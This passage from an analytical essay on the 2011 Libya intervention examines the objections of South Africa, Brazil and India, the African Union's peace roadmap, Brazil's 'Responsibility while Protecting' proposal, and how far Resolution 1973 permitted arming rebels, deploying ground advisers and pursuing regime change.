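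The evidence best fits the view that Russia and China knowingly took a risk, especially in Russia's case, because Medvedev said explicitly that he had known what he was doing. China made no comparable admission, but Li's unanswered questions show that he understood how much the text left open. The Oxford Martin School's *What a difference a year makes* describes the two governments' reaction as "buyers' remorse", which seems about right. They probably misjudged the size of the risk. Medvedev may have expected a short operation around Benghazi, as Gates did, and few people in March 2011 would have predicted that NATO would still be bombing in October.

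The intervening governments may still have broken the mandate. Churkin foresaw that they might go too far, but that did not amount to permission, and the sponsors did not supply the limits he had asked for. If the resolution's words ruled out what NATO did, then NATO broke the mandate, no matter how clearly Medvedev understood the danger when he chose to abstain.

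## South Africa, Brazil and India: support for protecting civilians, objection to the campaign

South Africa, Brazil and India made much the same complaint as Russia and China, but theirs is harder to attribute to self-interest. All three held elected seats on the Council in 2011, without a veto, and had voted for the February sanctions on Gaddafi's government. South Africa then also voted to authorize force.

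South Africa's objections were not wholly disinterested. Gaddafi had supported the African National Congress, the country's governing party, when it was in exile, and Libya was among the largest funders of the African Union, the continent's regional organization. But South Africa voted for Resolution 1973, which it would have been very unlikely to do if it had been trying to save Gaddafi.

### South Africa's yes vote and its caveats

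*South Africa Welcomes and Supports the UN Security Council's Resolution* (South African Embassy in Germany, 2011) reproduces a government statement issued the day after the vote. The South African government supported the resolution "with the necessary caveats" that Libya keep its sovereignty and territory, and that there be no foreign occupation or "unilateral military intervention under the pretext of protection of civilians". It hoped that states would respect both the letter and the spirit of the resolution.

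The statement also claimed that the vote was consistent with an African Union decision of 10 March, which had rejected foreign military intervention "whatever its form". That is difficult to accept, because air strikes by willing states are a form of foreign military intervention, and paragraph 4 plainly allowed them.

President Jacob Zuma took the same position before a crowd of about 10,000 in Cape Town soon after the vote. According to IOL's *SA's Libyan vote puzzle*, he wanted operations limited to enforcing the no-fly zone and protecting civilians, and said "no to the regime change doctrine".

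Baso Sangqu, South Africa's ambassador to the UN, explained his country's vote in the Mail & Guardian interview *SA at the UN*, published on 6 May 2011. He said Gaddafi had begun to sound like the interahamwe, the militia that carried out much of the killing in the Rwandan genocide. African leaders had rejected intervention without commenting on a no-fly zone, while Lebanon and the Arab League had asked for one. South Africa thought states close to a crisis usually understood it better. Its diplomats had also worked to ensure that the operative paragraphs did not allow foreign occupation. Sangqu insisted that nothing in the resolution legalized regime change but conceded that it had "sufficient loopholes" to enable abuse.

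One prominent ambassador told the newspaper that nobody at the UN believed South Africa had failed to understand how states would carry out the resolution. Other diplomats attributed the change of tone to opposition at home, where the youth league of Zuma's party saw the vote as an attack on a fellow African country. *The New York Times* had reported that Susan Rice fetched Sangqu from outside the chamber to make sure he voted yes, and there were rumours of a deal over a permanent Council seat. Sangqu answered that Pretoria had made the decision. Moore (2011), in *South Africa’s about-turn on Libya*, noted that the vote had surprised observers because it contradicted several tenets of South Africa's post-apartheid foreign policy.

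Tladi, the South African mission's legal adviser, gives a further reason to doubt that South Africa was naive. The first draft of Resolution 1970, in February, would have authorized "all necessary measures" to get humanitarian aid into Libya. A few delegations, which he does not name, had the phrase removed despite fierce resistance from the sponsors. So the mission had good reason to know, three weeks before the March vote, what the phrase could permit and how much the sponsors wanted it. Of the caveats South Africa announced, Resolution 1973 included the ban on occupation as an explicit limit on force, but not the warning against using civilian protection as a pretext.

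South Africa pressed its objection to the campaign harder as the bombing went on. In June its foreign minister, Maite Nkoana-Mashabane, told a joint meeting of the Security Council and the African Union that "our intention was never regime change", nor the targeting of individuals. She said repeated strikes on Gaddafi's residence had killed one of his sons and some of his grandchildren. NATO strongly denied targeting him, according to TimesLIVE's *South Africa warns of UN fallout from Libya strikes* (2011). In September Zuma told the General Assembly that the UN should never take sides in a conflict.

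By November South Africa was telling the Council that NATO had gone "far beyond the letter and spirit of resolution 1973", and that abusing an authorization to pursue regime change did not bode well for the Council's future action (South African Embassy in Germany). By Tladi's count, South Africa's disapproval reduced support for the operation to nine of the Council's fifteen members, the minimum needed to authorize force.

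### Brazil's and India's reasons for abstaining

Brazil's ambassador, Maria Luiza Ribeiro Viotti, said on 17 March that her abstention did not condone what the Libyan authorities had done. She objected mainly because she doubted that force would end the violence quickly and feared it might do "more harm than good to the very same civilians we are committed to protecting", according to the United Nations summary.

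India was more worried about how little the Council knew. In *We Have Abstained On The Resolution*, India's explanation of its vote, Manjeev Singh Puri (2011) pointed out that the Secretary-General's special envoy had just visited Libya but the Council had not yet seen his assessment, and that an African Union panel was about to go. Puri wanted to know which states would take part, with what assets, and how exactly they would enforce the measures, which were nearly the same questions Churkin had asked.

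Waiting for the envoy would have been dangerous because government troops were already close to Benghazi. Neither Brazil nor India explained how a political process would stop those troops in time. Their speeches are stronger as warnings about the months that followed, since both governments had seen that the Council was authorizing other states to go to war without knowing how they would fight.

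The campaign left what Oxford Research Group's *Brazil and the Responsibility While Protecting Initiative* calls a "trust deficit" between NATO's leaders and the BRICS (Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa). It attributes this partly to their exclusion, as non-permanent members, from the drafting of Resolution 1973, which is too simple an explanation. Russia and China are permanent members, Lebanon helped write the text as an elected member, and Sangqu said that he and others had worked a great deal on its operative clauses. South Africa objected to what was done with a text it had helped to shape.

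### The African Union's plan

On 10 March, a week before the Security Council voted, the African Union's Peace and Security Council, which handles conflicts on the continent, adopted its own "roadmap". The roadmap called for an immediate end to all hostilities, Libyan cooperation in delivering aid, protection for foreigners (including African migrant workers), and political reforms to remove the causes of the crisis. A committee of the leaders of Mauritania, Congo, Mali, South Africa and Uganda was to take it to both sides. Resolution 1973 took note of the committee and its aim of promoting dialogue, so African governments could say that the Security Council had backed negotiations in the same text that authorized force.

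According to the African Union's *Report of the Chairperson of the Commission* (2011), written in late April, the committee met in Mauritania on 19 March, the day the bombing began, and planned to fly to Libya the next morning. The flight ban meant it needed permission, which was refused. Its members did not reach Tripoli until 10 April. Gaddafi told them he accepted the roadmap, including outside monitors for a ceasefire.

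In Benghazi the next day they met the rebels' governing body, the Transitional National Council, which refused to negotiate a ceasefire until Gaddafi and his family gave up power and his army left the cities it had taken by force. The African leaders thought talks should start without preconditions, because the talks were meant to settle such questions. The rebels had some reason to be wary, since by Cameron's account Gaddafi had already announced one ceasefire and kept attacking. The African Union admitted that a ceasefire without a political settlement could split Libya between a government-held west and a rebel-held east.

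The intervening governments received the plan politely. In early April William Hague and NATO's secretary-general, Anders Fogh Rasmussen, agreed with the African Union's chief official, Jean Ping, that Libya needed a verifiable ceasefire and a political solution. On 13 April the Contact Group, the governments and organizations coordinating policy on Libya, welcomed the committee's efforts. But at talks in Washington a week later, American officials told Ping's delegation that any ceasefire should include Gaddafi giving up power. The delegation replied that Libyans should choose their own leaders.

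The Washington exchange is some of the best evidence for South Africa's complaint. If Ping's account is accurate, by late April the American terms for stopping the fighting included Gaddafi's departure, which Obama had promised to seek by non-military means. The account is one party's version of events, but it matches the joint article that Obama, Cameron and Sarkozy had published days before the exchange. Ping warned that any "convenient interpretation" of the resolution would weaken international law and make agreement harder.

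African governments had another reason to feel bypassed that spring. In Côte d'Ivoire, Laurent Gbagbo refused to give up the presidency after a disputed election. African leaders were still seeking agreement on a political settlement when the Council authorized the UN mission there to use force, on 30 March. Gbagbo's rivals captured him on 11 April, the same day African leaders were in Benghazi, after French and UN strikes had weakened him.

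After a meeting in Pretoria on 26 June, the African Union welcomed a further concession from Gaddafi, who had agreed to stay out of the negotiations. The plan now called for both sides to suspend hostilities and then begin a national dialogue on a full ceasefire, reconciliation and a transition. But Gaddafi could stay out of the talks and still remain in office and command his army. The rebels rejected the proposal in early July because it did not require him to step down, and NATO's campaign continued.

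### "Responsibility while protecting"

Brazil tried to turn its objections into rules. On 21 September 2011 President Dilma Rousseff told the General Assembly that people said much about the responsibility to protect but little about "responsibility while protecting". She also said that force must always be a last resort. *Brazil's Responsibility while Protecting*, an article in a Nicaraguan journal, quotes the speech. *Brazil as a Norm Entrepreneur* (2013), a working paper from the Berlin think tank GPPi, reports that a group of young diplomats in the foreign ministry quickly drafted a concept paper. Viotti presented the concept paper (UN document A/66/551–S/2011/701) to the Security Council on 9 November, two weeks after the vote to end the Libyan authorization.

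Brazil's 2011 paper "Responsibility while Protecting" accepted that the Council may authorize force to protect people from mass atrocities, but proposed limits on how the Council reaches that decision and on what happens afterwards.

Brazil wanted the Council to favour prevention and to use force only as a last resort, after exhausting peaceful means. Its diplomats at first described these as stages to be followed in order, but the UN Charter does not require that order.

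On proportionality, the paper said that force should be no greater than the Council's objective required and must never cause more harm than it was authorized to prevent. On the night of the vote, Viotti had raised the fear that force would do more harm than good. The rule is hard to apply because commanders and critics would have to compare the damage they can see with massacres that did not happen.

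The paper also called for authorizations to set strict legal, operational and time limits. Resolution 1973 had no time limit. States using force should also keep to the letter and spirit of the mandate, the paper said, a phrase South Africa had been using since March.

Finally, Brazil wanted the Council to monitor how states interpreted and carried out its resolutions, and to hold them accountable. States had to report what they did in Libya, but no procedure obliged the Council to judge whether their actions still served the resolution's purpose. Brazil's last two demands closely resemble the tests for a valid delegation of force that Blokker and de Wet had proposed.

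Western governments objected that the proposal would slow or block action when people were in immediate danger. This objection is strongest against the demand to exhaust peaceful means first, which would let a government gain time by agreeing to talks while its army advanced. It is weaker against a time limit or a duty to report, since neither would have to delay the first strike. Monitoring posed a different risk to the intervening governments because it would have given Russia and China a formal opportunity to challenge an operation already under way.

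Libya was an awkward case for both sides of this argument. The Council had tried measures short of force first, so its March decision could have passed a moderate test of last resort. Most of the later complaints from Brazil, India and South Africa concerned what happened after that decision, which monitoring and limits on the mandate would have addressed more directly than such a test.

Brazil's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2012) announced a debate on the idea at UN headquarters on 21 February 2012, in which the foreign minister, Antonio Patriota, would take part. India was sympathetic. Its permanent representative, Hardeep Singh Puri, argued that month that the response to a crisis should be "calibrated and gradual", and said that Libya had "already given R2P [the responsibility to protect] a bad name" (OdishaTV). That September, according to The Hindu, he called the air strikes a complete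 violation of Resolution 1973. He also suggested that powerful states had perhaps stayed out of Rwanda and Srebrenica because there was no oil there. India had not made this charge about motives when it abstained.

Brazil softened its position on the most criticized point, the sequence of measures. Its diplomats explained that the sequence was meant to be logical, a matter of political prudence, and that the Council did not have to try every peaceful measure first. The Igarapé Institute (2013), a Brazilian think tank, was by then describing how officials "used to interpret" last resort. At a later UN dialogue on the responsibility to protect, several delegates supported Brazil's paper, according to a UN press release reprinted by Investidura, a Brazilian legal website.

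Despite this support, the Council never adopted the paper's guidelines or created the monitoring procedure, and Brazil gradually stopped campaigning for them. Brazil had little leverage to do more, because its elected term on the Council ended seven weeks after Viotti presented the paper, and it did not return until 2022. South Africa and India stayed on through 2012. All three had already abstained on the October 2011 draft resolution on Syria. Ahlin quotes South Africa's government as fearing that the draft was part of a "hidden agenda" of regime change.

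## What the text of Resolution 1973 allowed

South Africa accused NATO of going beyond the letter and spirit of Resolution 1973, and Brazil wanted every future intervention to respect the letter and spirit of its mandate. Only two of the resolution's 29 paragraphs, 4 and 8, authorize states to take all necessary measures, and most of the legal argument is about paragraph 4.

Paragraph 8 allowed states to enforce the ban on flights. They had to notify the UN Secretary-General and the head of the Arab League, and supply a concept of operations, an outline of how they planned to enforce the ban. Paragraph 4 allowed states to protect "civilians and civilian populated areas under threat of attack" despite the arms embargo, but ruled out a foreign occupation force. It required states to report, but not to supply a concept of operations.

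### How lawyers interpret a Council resolution

The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties sets out the agreed rule for interpreting treaties, which is to read the words in good faith and in their ordinary meaning, in context and in light of the treaty's purpose. Security Council resolutions differ from treaties because they can bind every UN member, including those that had no part in writing them, while a treaty binds only the states that join it. Treaty negotiators may also spend years on the wording. Ahlin quotes the lawyer Michael Wood's observation that non-lawyers often draft resolutions, in haste and under political pressure.

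The International Court of Justice, the UN's main court, has given some guidance on how to interpret Security Council resolutions. In its 1971 advisory opinion on Namibia, it decided whether a resolution was binding by considering the text, the discussions that led to it, the Charter provisions the Council had invoked, and any other circumstances that might help. In its 2010 opinion on Kosovo's declaration of independence, it held that the rules for interpreting treaties were useful but not enough, because a resolution is the product of a vote and represents the view of a single body. It said interpreters might also need to look at what Council members said when they adopted the resolution, the Council's other resolutions on the same issue, and the later practice of UN organs and affected states.

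Lawyers disagree about how much each kind of evidence should count. Wood wants interpreters to give effect to the Council's intentions, which makes the political background and the drafting history important. Jochen Frowein would rely on how a neutral observer reads the words, and does not think the private intentions of Council members should decide anything. Ahlin prefers something close to Wood's approach but admits that, because the bargaining is mostly private, the states that took part are better placed than anyone else to claim they know what the Council meant. For Libya, that would favour Britain, France and the United States. Erika de Wet's approach would work against them, because she would interpret vague language in an authorization restrictively, to stop volunteer states from using force for almost any objective.

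### "All necessary measures"

Nobody seriously disputes that the phrase "all necessary measures" allowed military force. The Council had used similar language since Resolution 678 of 1990, on Iraq's occupation of Kuwait. But the meaning of such wording depends on its context. Resolution 1970, adopted in February 2011, required states to take "the necessary measures" to enforce its arms embargo and travel ban, and no state took that as permission to bomb Libya. Ahlin emphasizes that in March the Council explicitly "authorized" states to act. Unlike Resolution 1970, Resolution 1973 also invoked Chapter VII without limiting itself to Article 41, which covers measures short of force.

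The drafting of Resolution 1970 shows how well Council members understood this. The sponsors had to drop the phrase from their first draft, which the American delegation circulated on the afternoon of 25 February, a day before the vote. Tladi notes that the phrase stood in paragraph 25, on the return of humanitarian agencies, and that the preamble did not mention Article 41, so the draft could have supported a military operation. The final preamble limited the resolution to Article 41, and the paragraph on aid merely called on states "to facilitate and support" the agencies' return.

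Under the Kosovo opinion, this related resolution can be used as evidence of what the phrase meant in March. Tladi also thinks the February draft may show that the sponsors already intended to use force. That is possible, but the draft was about getting aid into Libya, so it is poor evidence that anyone was then planning an air war to bring down the government.

Ahlin thinks the word "necessary" also limits how much force states can use. Dapo Akande, a lecturer in international law at Oxford, disagreed in a post on a university blog in the first days of the bombing. He argued that the Council uses the whole phrase "all necessary measures" as shorthand for permission to use force, and that the limit comes from the stated objective. He thought lawyers should therefore ask whether the overall level and direction of force went beyond what the objective required, as they do with self-defence,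 rather than whether every strike was essential. He would also give commanders some discretion, unless critics could show that a less forceful option was available.

Akande's test describes the Council's past practice better than a strike-by-strike test would. Terry's *The Libya intervention (2011)* is one of the harshest legal critiques of the campaign, but he too accepts that states did not have to show that each measure was strictly necessary. He denies, however, that they could do whatever might plausibly help civilians. He thinks the rest of paragraph 4 and of the resolution set much tighter limits.

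### Threats of attack, retreating troops and command centres

Paragraph 4 protected places as well as people. Akande thought this important because an army may lawfully attack enemy fighters in a town, but the town is still a "civilian populated area" under threat of attack. On this reading, states could use force to stop Gaddafi's army from retaking any town the rebels held, even if the army aimed only at rebel fighters. Akande concluded that the resolution was really about stopping Gaddafi's forces from winning the civil war. Williams and Popken (2011), in *Security Council Resolution 1973 on Libya*, praise the same clause as "cleverly drafted". Both were giving free legal help to the rebels' governing council, so they were not neutral, but their praise suggests how useful the wording was to the rebels.

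The place also had to be "under threat of attack". Philippe Sands, a law professor in London whom Akande quotes, pointed out that these words cover more than actual attacks. Terry replies that the threat had to be real and impending, like the one to Benghazi, which the Council named as its example. The wording favours Sands. The Council wrote "including Benghazi", so it had other places in mind. It also did not require the threat to be imminent, though it did thirteen days later in Resolution 1975 on Côte d'Ivoire, which authorized UN troops to protect civilians "under imminent threat of physical violence".

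Even on Sands's reading, force was allowed only if there was a threat to some place. Retreating troops might return, as Hague argued, and paragraph 4 did not require pilots to wait until they did. The link to a threat was weaker once the troops were far from any rebel town or had abandoned their vehicles. The text does not specify how likely a return had to be, so the lawfulness of strikes on retreating troops depends largely on military facts and on how much discretion the commanders deserve.

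The text is clearer about air support for rebels advancing on towns that wanted Gaddafi to stay. Akande raised that question at the end of March, in the University of Oxford's *Does SC Resolution 1973 Permit Coalition Military Support for the Libyan Rebels?*. Terry quotes two *New York Times* reporters who wondered that month how the allies could justify hitting government forces around Sirte if those forces had the townspeople's support and threatened no civilians. Paragraph 4 did not specify who the attacker had to be. Sirte was also a civilian populated area, so by Akande's own broad reading the resolution allowed states to protect it from a rebel assault. Bombing to help that assault is hard to fit within paragraph 4, unless the troops in Sirte were a danger to another town.

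Paragraph 4 of Resolution 1973 authorized states to protect civilians but did not require them to. Terry therefore goes too far when he writes that NATO also had a duty to protect Gaddafi's supporters from the rebels. A government that did nothing while rebels abused loyalists favored one side, but it did not violate the authorization.

Strikes on command centres are easier to justify than strikes on troops in retreat, because an attack on a town needs someone to direct it. Malcolm Shaw, another of the lawyers Akande quotes, thought that the coalition could hit Libya's military command structure, airfields and anti-aircraft batteries, but not the finance ministry. Some of these targets also fell under paragraph 8, because they helped Libyan aircraft to fly. The resolution allowed strikes on Gaddafi's compound to the extent that his officers used it to run the war, but not simply because he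 lived there.

Terry lists other targets that look more doubtful: a television station in June, three television transmitters in July, and a factory at Brega that made pipes for Libya's water system. His source for the factory is a book called *The Illegal War on Libya*, so that report needs some caution. On any reading of paragraph 4, NATO had to connect such targets to attacks on civilians, and weakening the government's grip on power was not enough to justify hitting them.

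The British government was divided over whether states could deliberately target Gaddafi. Henderson (2011) records in *International Measures for the Protection of Civilians in Libya and Côte d'Ivoire* that David Cameron and the head of the armed forces, General David Richards, considered it forbidden, while Liam Fox and William Hague would not rule it out. The summary of the attorney general's advice did not address the point. The lawyers Akande, Sands and Ryszard Piotrowicz thought that paragraph 4 could allow it if killing him was necessary to protect civilians. The wording supports their view, since it exempts nobody. But as Henderson points out, the resolution did not suspend the laws of war, so an attacker also needed a military target and had to weigh the danger to bystanders, such as the relatives who died with Gaddafi's son on 30 April.

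### Arming the rebels

Paragraph 9 of Resolution 1970 banned the supply of arms, military training and technical assistance to all of Libya, including the rebels. Paragraph 4 of Resolution 1973 then authorized all necessary measures "notwithstanding" that ban. In late March the American secretary of state, Hillary Clinton, said the new resolution had "amended or overrode the absolute prohibition on arms to anyone in Libya". Cameron told Parliament much the same, adding that Britain had not decided to send arms.

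Russia's foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, denied that the coalition had any right to arm the rebels. Rasmussen, NATO's secretary-general, also said that the alliance was in Libya to protect people, not to arm them. According to a German newspaper cited by Terry, Juppé said that month that the resolutions did not provide for arms deliveries and that France favoured reading them strictly. By the end of June, France had airdropped weapons to the rebels, and French diplomats were defending this in the Council by citing the clause that Juppé had apparently read as not allowing it.

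"Notwithstanding" means "in spite of", so the clause in paragraph 4 cannot have reconfirmed the embargo, as Terry argues it did. Paragraph 13 gives him more support, because it calls for "strict implementation" of the embargo and sets up inspections of ships and aircraft to enforce it. The two paragraphs are compatible if the embargo was the general rule and paragraph 4 made an exception to it.

The size of the exception is less clear, but the clause seems to have been meant for something other than letting foreign forces bring their own weapons. Henderson notes that the arms embargo the Council placed on Iraq in 1990 did not stop the coalition from taking weapons there for its own use under Resolution 678, so foreign forces presumably did not need an exception in Libya either. Henderson also reports that the United States added the word "notwithstanding" during the drafting. The United States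 plainly wanted the option of supplying someone other than its own forces.

The exception is still part of the sentence about protecting civilians, so states could send arms only for that purpose. Rifles for people defending Misrata against a siege would qualify far more easily than rifles for an advance on a loyalist town. *Can the Allies Lawfully Arm the Lybian Rebels?*, a post on an international lawyers' blog at the end of March, called the American and British argument "far from obvious", because it used a general phrase to get around a specific ban and implied that the Council had taken sides without admitting it. Under the text, therefore, arming the rebels was not always illegal, but whether any particular delivery was lawful remains unsettled. Training them raises the same question, since paragraph 9 banned that too. Britain could more easily defend sending body armour, because the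 embargo already had an exception for non-lethal equipment intended only for humanitarian or protective use.

### Foreign troops on the ground

Resolution 1973 excluded "a foreign occupation force of any form". Ahlin shows that this was narrower than a ban on ground troops, which is how many people read it. In the laws of war, as defined through the Hague Convention of 1907 and the Geneva Conventions of 1949, occupation means effective control over all or part of another state's territory, so soldiers can enter a country without occupying it. Ahlin argues that the Council could have written "ground forces" if it had wanted to keep all foreign troops out.

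The words "of any form on any part of Libyan territory" rule out even small or temporary occupations, but they still apply only to occupation. This reading fits the speeches on 17 March, when the ambassadors of Lebanon and Nigeria both welcomed the clause as a bar to occupation. The summary of the meeting does not record either of them promising that no foreign soldier would enter Libya. Some analysts noticed this limit early. The Washington Institute, an American think tank, suggested that the clause might allow airstrike controllers in places such as Misrata.

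Britain, France and Italy announced in April that they were sending officers to advise the rebels, and the press had already reported American and British covert teams in Libya. These small groups held no territory, so on the most natural reading their presence did not breach the clause excluding a foreign occupation force. Whether their activities fell within paragraph 4, which authorized measures to protect civilians, is a separate question. Guiding aircraft to guns that were shelling a town clearly did, but planning an offensive to capture the capital was much harder to justify.

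### Continuing until the government fell

Resolution 1973 neither required Gaddafi to resign nor expressly forbade states from removing him. In *The Legality of the NATO Bombing in Libya* (2013), the Norwegian lawyers Geir Ulfstein and Hege Føsund Christiansen accept that NATO's actions to protect civilians were within the mandate, but conclude that operations aimed at overthrowing the government were an illegal use of force. Their view has the advantage of treating the strikes outside Benghazi as lawful even if later ones were not. It is hard to apply, however, because a single strike on a tank column could both protect a town and help bring down the government, and the pilots' commanders might have wanted both.

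Ahlin answers that overthrowing the government could itself be a lawful means. The Council set the goal of protecting civilians, and if the government was the one attacking them, defeating it might be the only way to reach that goal. Ahlin quotes Mehrdad Payandeh, another international lawyer, in support, but Payandeh's claim is more cautious. Payandeh thinks regime change may not have been a legitimate goal but could be "a legitimate consequence" of measures that states took to protect civilians. On his view, NATO could keep hitting forces that threatened towns even if the government collapsed as a result. Ahlin's argument would also allow NATO to choose targets in order to make the government collapse, which does not follow from Payandeh's view. Paust, in *Constitutionality of U.S. Participation in the United Nations-Authorized War in Libya*, also goes further than Payandeh, arguing that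 support for regime change eventually became reasonably necessary to protect civilians.

Ahlin supports his reading with the Council's debates and an earlier resolution on Libya. Britain told the Council on 17 March that Libyans should be able to determine their future "free from the tyranny of the Al-Qadhafi regime". In February the Council had unanimously referred Libya to the International Criminal Court. Ahlin takes this to mean that it expected Gaddafi to face trial rather than go on governing. He also stresses that no state said in March that regime change was out of the question.

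This evidence is weaker than it looks. Ahlin concedes that the speeches were about peaceful transitions. The court referral was part of a resolution that the Council had carefully limited to measures without force, so the referral cannot show that the Council approved of removing Gaddafi by bombing. The silence also proves little, because Russia had asked what the limits on the use of force would be and got no answer, and South Africa had warned in the chamber against intervention under the pretext of protecting civilians.

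Terry finds opposing evidence in the rest of the resolution. Its preamble affirms Libya's sovereignty and independence, paragraph 1 demands a ceasefire, and paragraph 2 backs a dialogue leading to political reforms. The preamble is weak evidence, since the same resolution authorized states to bomb Libya without its consent. Paragraph 2 is stronger, because talks about reform imply a government to talk to. But it also calls for a solution that meets "the legitimate demands of the Libyan people", and Payandeh doubts that any solution could have done so with Gaddafi in power.

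Paragraph 28 is harder for Ahlin to explain. In it, the Council said it was ready to strengthen, suspend or lift its measures depending on "compliance by the Libyan authorities". This makes sense only if those authorities could comply and the measures could then end. The Council therefore considered it possible that Gaddafi's government would stop its attacks and survive, at least for a time. It also kept for itself the decision on whether the government had done enough. When Obama, Cameron and Sarkozy declared in April that NATO would have to continue as long as Gaddafi held power, they ruled out a result that paragraph 28 had left possible.

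Reading the mandate as permission to overthrow the government also creates a problem under Blokker's test of a narrow objective. Tladi finds that protecting civilians is a clear enough objective to pass it. If paragraph 4 also allowed volunteer states to decide who should govern Libya, the objective would be much less narrow and the validity of the authorization would be open to doubt, so a defender of the campaign has a good reason not to read the paragraph too broadly.

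Tladi also concludes that the Council had approved regime change, but he bases this on later practice, the last item on the Kosovo opinion's list, rather than on the text. He declines to judge whether the campaign was lawful. Council members discussed the operation frequently, and the Council as a body never objected to it. After Gaddafi's fall, it eased the sanctions and ended the authorization in an orderly way. Tladi argues that by acquiescing, the Council took ownership of the operation and adopted the interpretation that NATO had acted on. Ahlin makes a similar point about the May debate on protecting civilians, in which he counts more states supporting the operation than opposing it. He admits that the support was in general terms while the objections were specific.

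The argument from acquiescence is weakened because the states conducting the campaign held vetoes, so the Council could not easily have objected. De Wet has proposed that an authorization should lapse when most permanent members, or most of the Council, stop supporting it. Three of the five permanent members were leading the war, so a majority of them could not have withdrawn support unless one of the three changed sides. Tladi counts nine supporters on the Council, enough to keep the authorization in force under de Wet's second test, though members were openly arguing about the mandate. The best evidence for Tladi is the unanimous vote for Resolution 2009 in September, but that resolution did not endorse NATO's interpretation of the mandate.

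On the text alone, Ulfstein and Christiansen are closer to the truth than Ahlin, with Payandeh's qualification. Paragraph 4 allowed the intervening governments to accept Gaddafi's fall as a result of protecting civilians, but not to keep fighting in order to bring it about. Which of these they were doing at any given time cannot be determined from the text, because it depends on whether civilians could have been made safe without removing him. The Stimson Center, an American research institute, noted early in the campaign that helping the rebels' operations fell outside the resolution unless the government itself counted as an imminent threat to civilians anywhere in Libya. If it did, regime change became a humanitarian objective as well as a political one.

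### Whether the ambiguity was deliberate

Some of the ambiguity was almost certainly deliberate. The United States itself inserted "notwithstanding", and Clinton was relying on the word within two weeks. The sponsors excluded an "occupation force" when they could have excluded ground troops. Piotrowicz thought the British government was prudent to avoid spelling out how far force could go, since a clear answer might have limited its options later. Lawyers made it easier for governments to leave the limits unstated. On 29 March Orford (2011) remarked on how quickly legal experts had suggested that the resolution covered any action thought necessary to protect civilians and the areas they lived in.

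The sponsors more likely left regime change out of the text than hid a permission to overthrow Gaddafi in its wording. If they had hidden one, they would probably have agreed on what it meant, yet within days British ministers and their top general were contradicting one another about whether they could target him. Openly authorizing regime change would probably have lost South Africa's vote and perhaps drawn a Russian or Chinese veto, while openly forbidding it might have been unacceptable to Britain and France. Leaving the matter out allowed the vote to go ahead that night.

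Resolution 1973 barred a foreign occupation force but did not bar removing the government. The states that feared a wider war share some responsibility for this omission, because a few delegations had shown in February that they could change a draft. The public record does not show whether anyone proposed such a bar.

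## Whether protecting civilians required removing Gaddafi

The campaign's defenders can argue that even if Resolution 1973 did not let states keep fighting to bring down the government, this made no practical difference, because Libyans could not be safe while Gaddafi ruled. That factual claim needs to be assessed separately for two situations. In March 2011, Gaddafi's army was about to attack Benghazi. For the next seven months, the intervening governments kept bombing while the rebels fought their way to Tripoli and Sirte.

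### The pause that Britain planned

The House of Commons Foreign Affairs Committee later concluded that the coalition had secured Benghazi less than a day after the first French air strikes.

General David Richards, who headed the British armed forces in 2011, told the Foreign Affairs Committee in January 2016 that the British military plan began with evacuating non-combatants from Libya and went on to preventing the fall of Benghazi. He had then expected a pause, perhaps with a ceasefire, in which politicians could try again to negotiate with Gaddafi. If Gaddafi refused and civilians were still in considerable danger, the bombing might have to resume.

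Britain's allies did not accept the pause, and Richards said that events moved too fast for it to gain much support in London. Almost at once, the next phase of the campaign became regime change. Even while Benghazi was in danger, an increasingly influential group had begun to argue that really protecting civilians required removing Gaddafi. Richards asked what they would do once he was gone, but said most people rather ignored the question. By April "we were all focused on regime change".

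On the same day, Liam Fox told the committee that there had never been a plan for regime change. He and Richards may differ partly over timing, since Richards agreed that the National Security Council, the group of ministers directing British policy, had not planned for it at first. But Richards counted regime change as one of the campaign's five phases. The British government later dated the shift in its thinking to June 2011, and Richards placed it about two months earlier.

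Richards said that the aim of protecting civilians had "morphed almost ineluctably" into that of removing Gaddafi. His own evidence suggests that the change was less inevitable. He spoke of "checkpoints" at which political efforts could have resumed, and he thought that Britain could have insisted on some kind of ceasefire because the rebels depended on foreign support. He said this did not happen because the rebels had the momentum and felt no need to stop, and London found that it did not control the process it had helped to start. The intervening governments could therefore have paused in late March, but that would have meant pressing the people they had just rescued to stop fighting a man they had good reason to fear.

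### Foreign help for the rebels, and the civilians NATO killed

Air power did not win the war alone. Richards said that troops from Qatar and the United Arab Emirates had played a major part in the ground operation, and he doubted that Gaddafi would have fallen in the same way without them and the Libyan militias. The political scientist Alan Kuperman, a prominent critic of the campaign, writes that Qatar covertly sent hundreds of soldiers. France airdropped weapons to the rebels, and Britain had a few people with them, mostly in rear areas.

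Western special forces also marked targets for the aircraft, according to Frederic Wehrey of the Carnegie Endowment, an American research institute. In an interview with Airwars, a group that monitors civilian deaths in war, he said that NATO and the rebels coordinated closely, although NATO officers insisted that they were not acting as the rebels' air force (Imhof 2021).

Some of this help protected civilians directly. Spotters on the ground made the bombing more accurate, and people defending a besieged city needed weapons. But the foreign soldiers and advisers also helped the offensive that captured Tripoli, so it is hard to believe that the governments that sent them were indifferent to who won.

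*When the world's at stake*, a War on the Rocks review of Christopher Chivvis's history of the campaign, treats NATO's halting pace as evidence that it was not simply trying to smash Gaddafi's forces. The reviewer argues that the United States could have done that quickly with overwhelming force. Instead, officers from several countries studied possible strikes and sent them for fast-tracked political approval. This is good evidence that the governments feared political mistakes, but weaker evidence about their aim, since a government can be careful even when it is trying to overthrow another.

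NATO reported about 7,600 strikes. The bombing killed civilians, but the number is uncertain. The UN commission of inquiry examined 20 incidents and found about 60 civilian deaths, while Human Rights Watch documented at least 72. Ten years later, Airwars reviewed media reports, social media posts and earlier investigations, and estimated that NATO and its allies had killed between 223 and 403 civilians. Libyan sources claimed as many as 800, but Airwars thought Gaddafi's supporters had greatly exaggerated the higher claims.

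Even the highest of these figures is small for a seven-month air war. The commission called the campaign "highly precise" and found that NATO had been determined to avoid civilian casualties. NATO did much worse at accounting for casualties afterwards. A writer for openDemocracy pointed out that neither NATO nor Britain gave any casualty figures with their attack totals, though there had been more than 9,000 attacks.

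By 2021 neither NATO nor any of its members had publicly admitted to any civilian deaths. NATO came closest after a strike on the Souq al-Joumaa district of Tripoli on 19 June 2011, when it acknowledged that a weapon had malfunctioned and might have caused casualties. Mohammed Al Gharari, who lost five relatives in the strike, told Airwars that no official had contacted the family in ten years.

Kuperman accuses NATO of attacking Libyan forces "indiscriminately", but his examples are troops who were retreating, or who were stationed in Gaddafi's home town of Sirte and threatened no civilians. His complaint is about NATO's choice of targets. The commission's praise for precision does not address it, because an accurate strike can still hit forces that threaten no one.

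### Whether Benghazi faced a massacre

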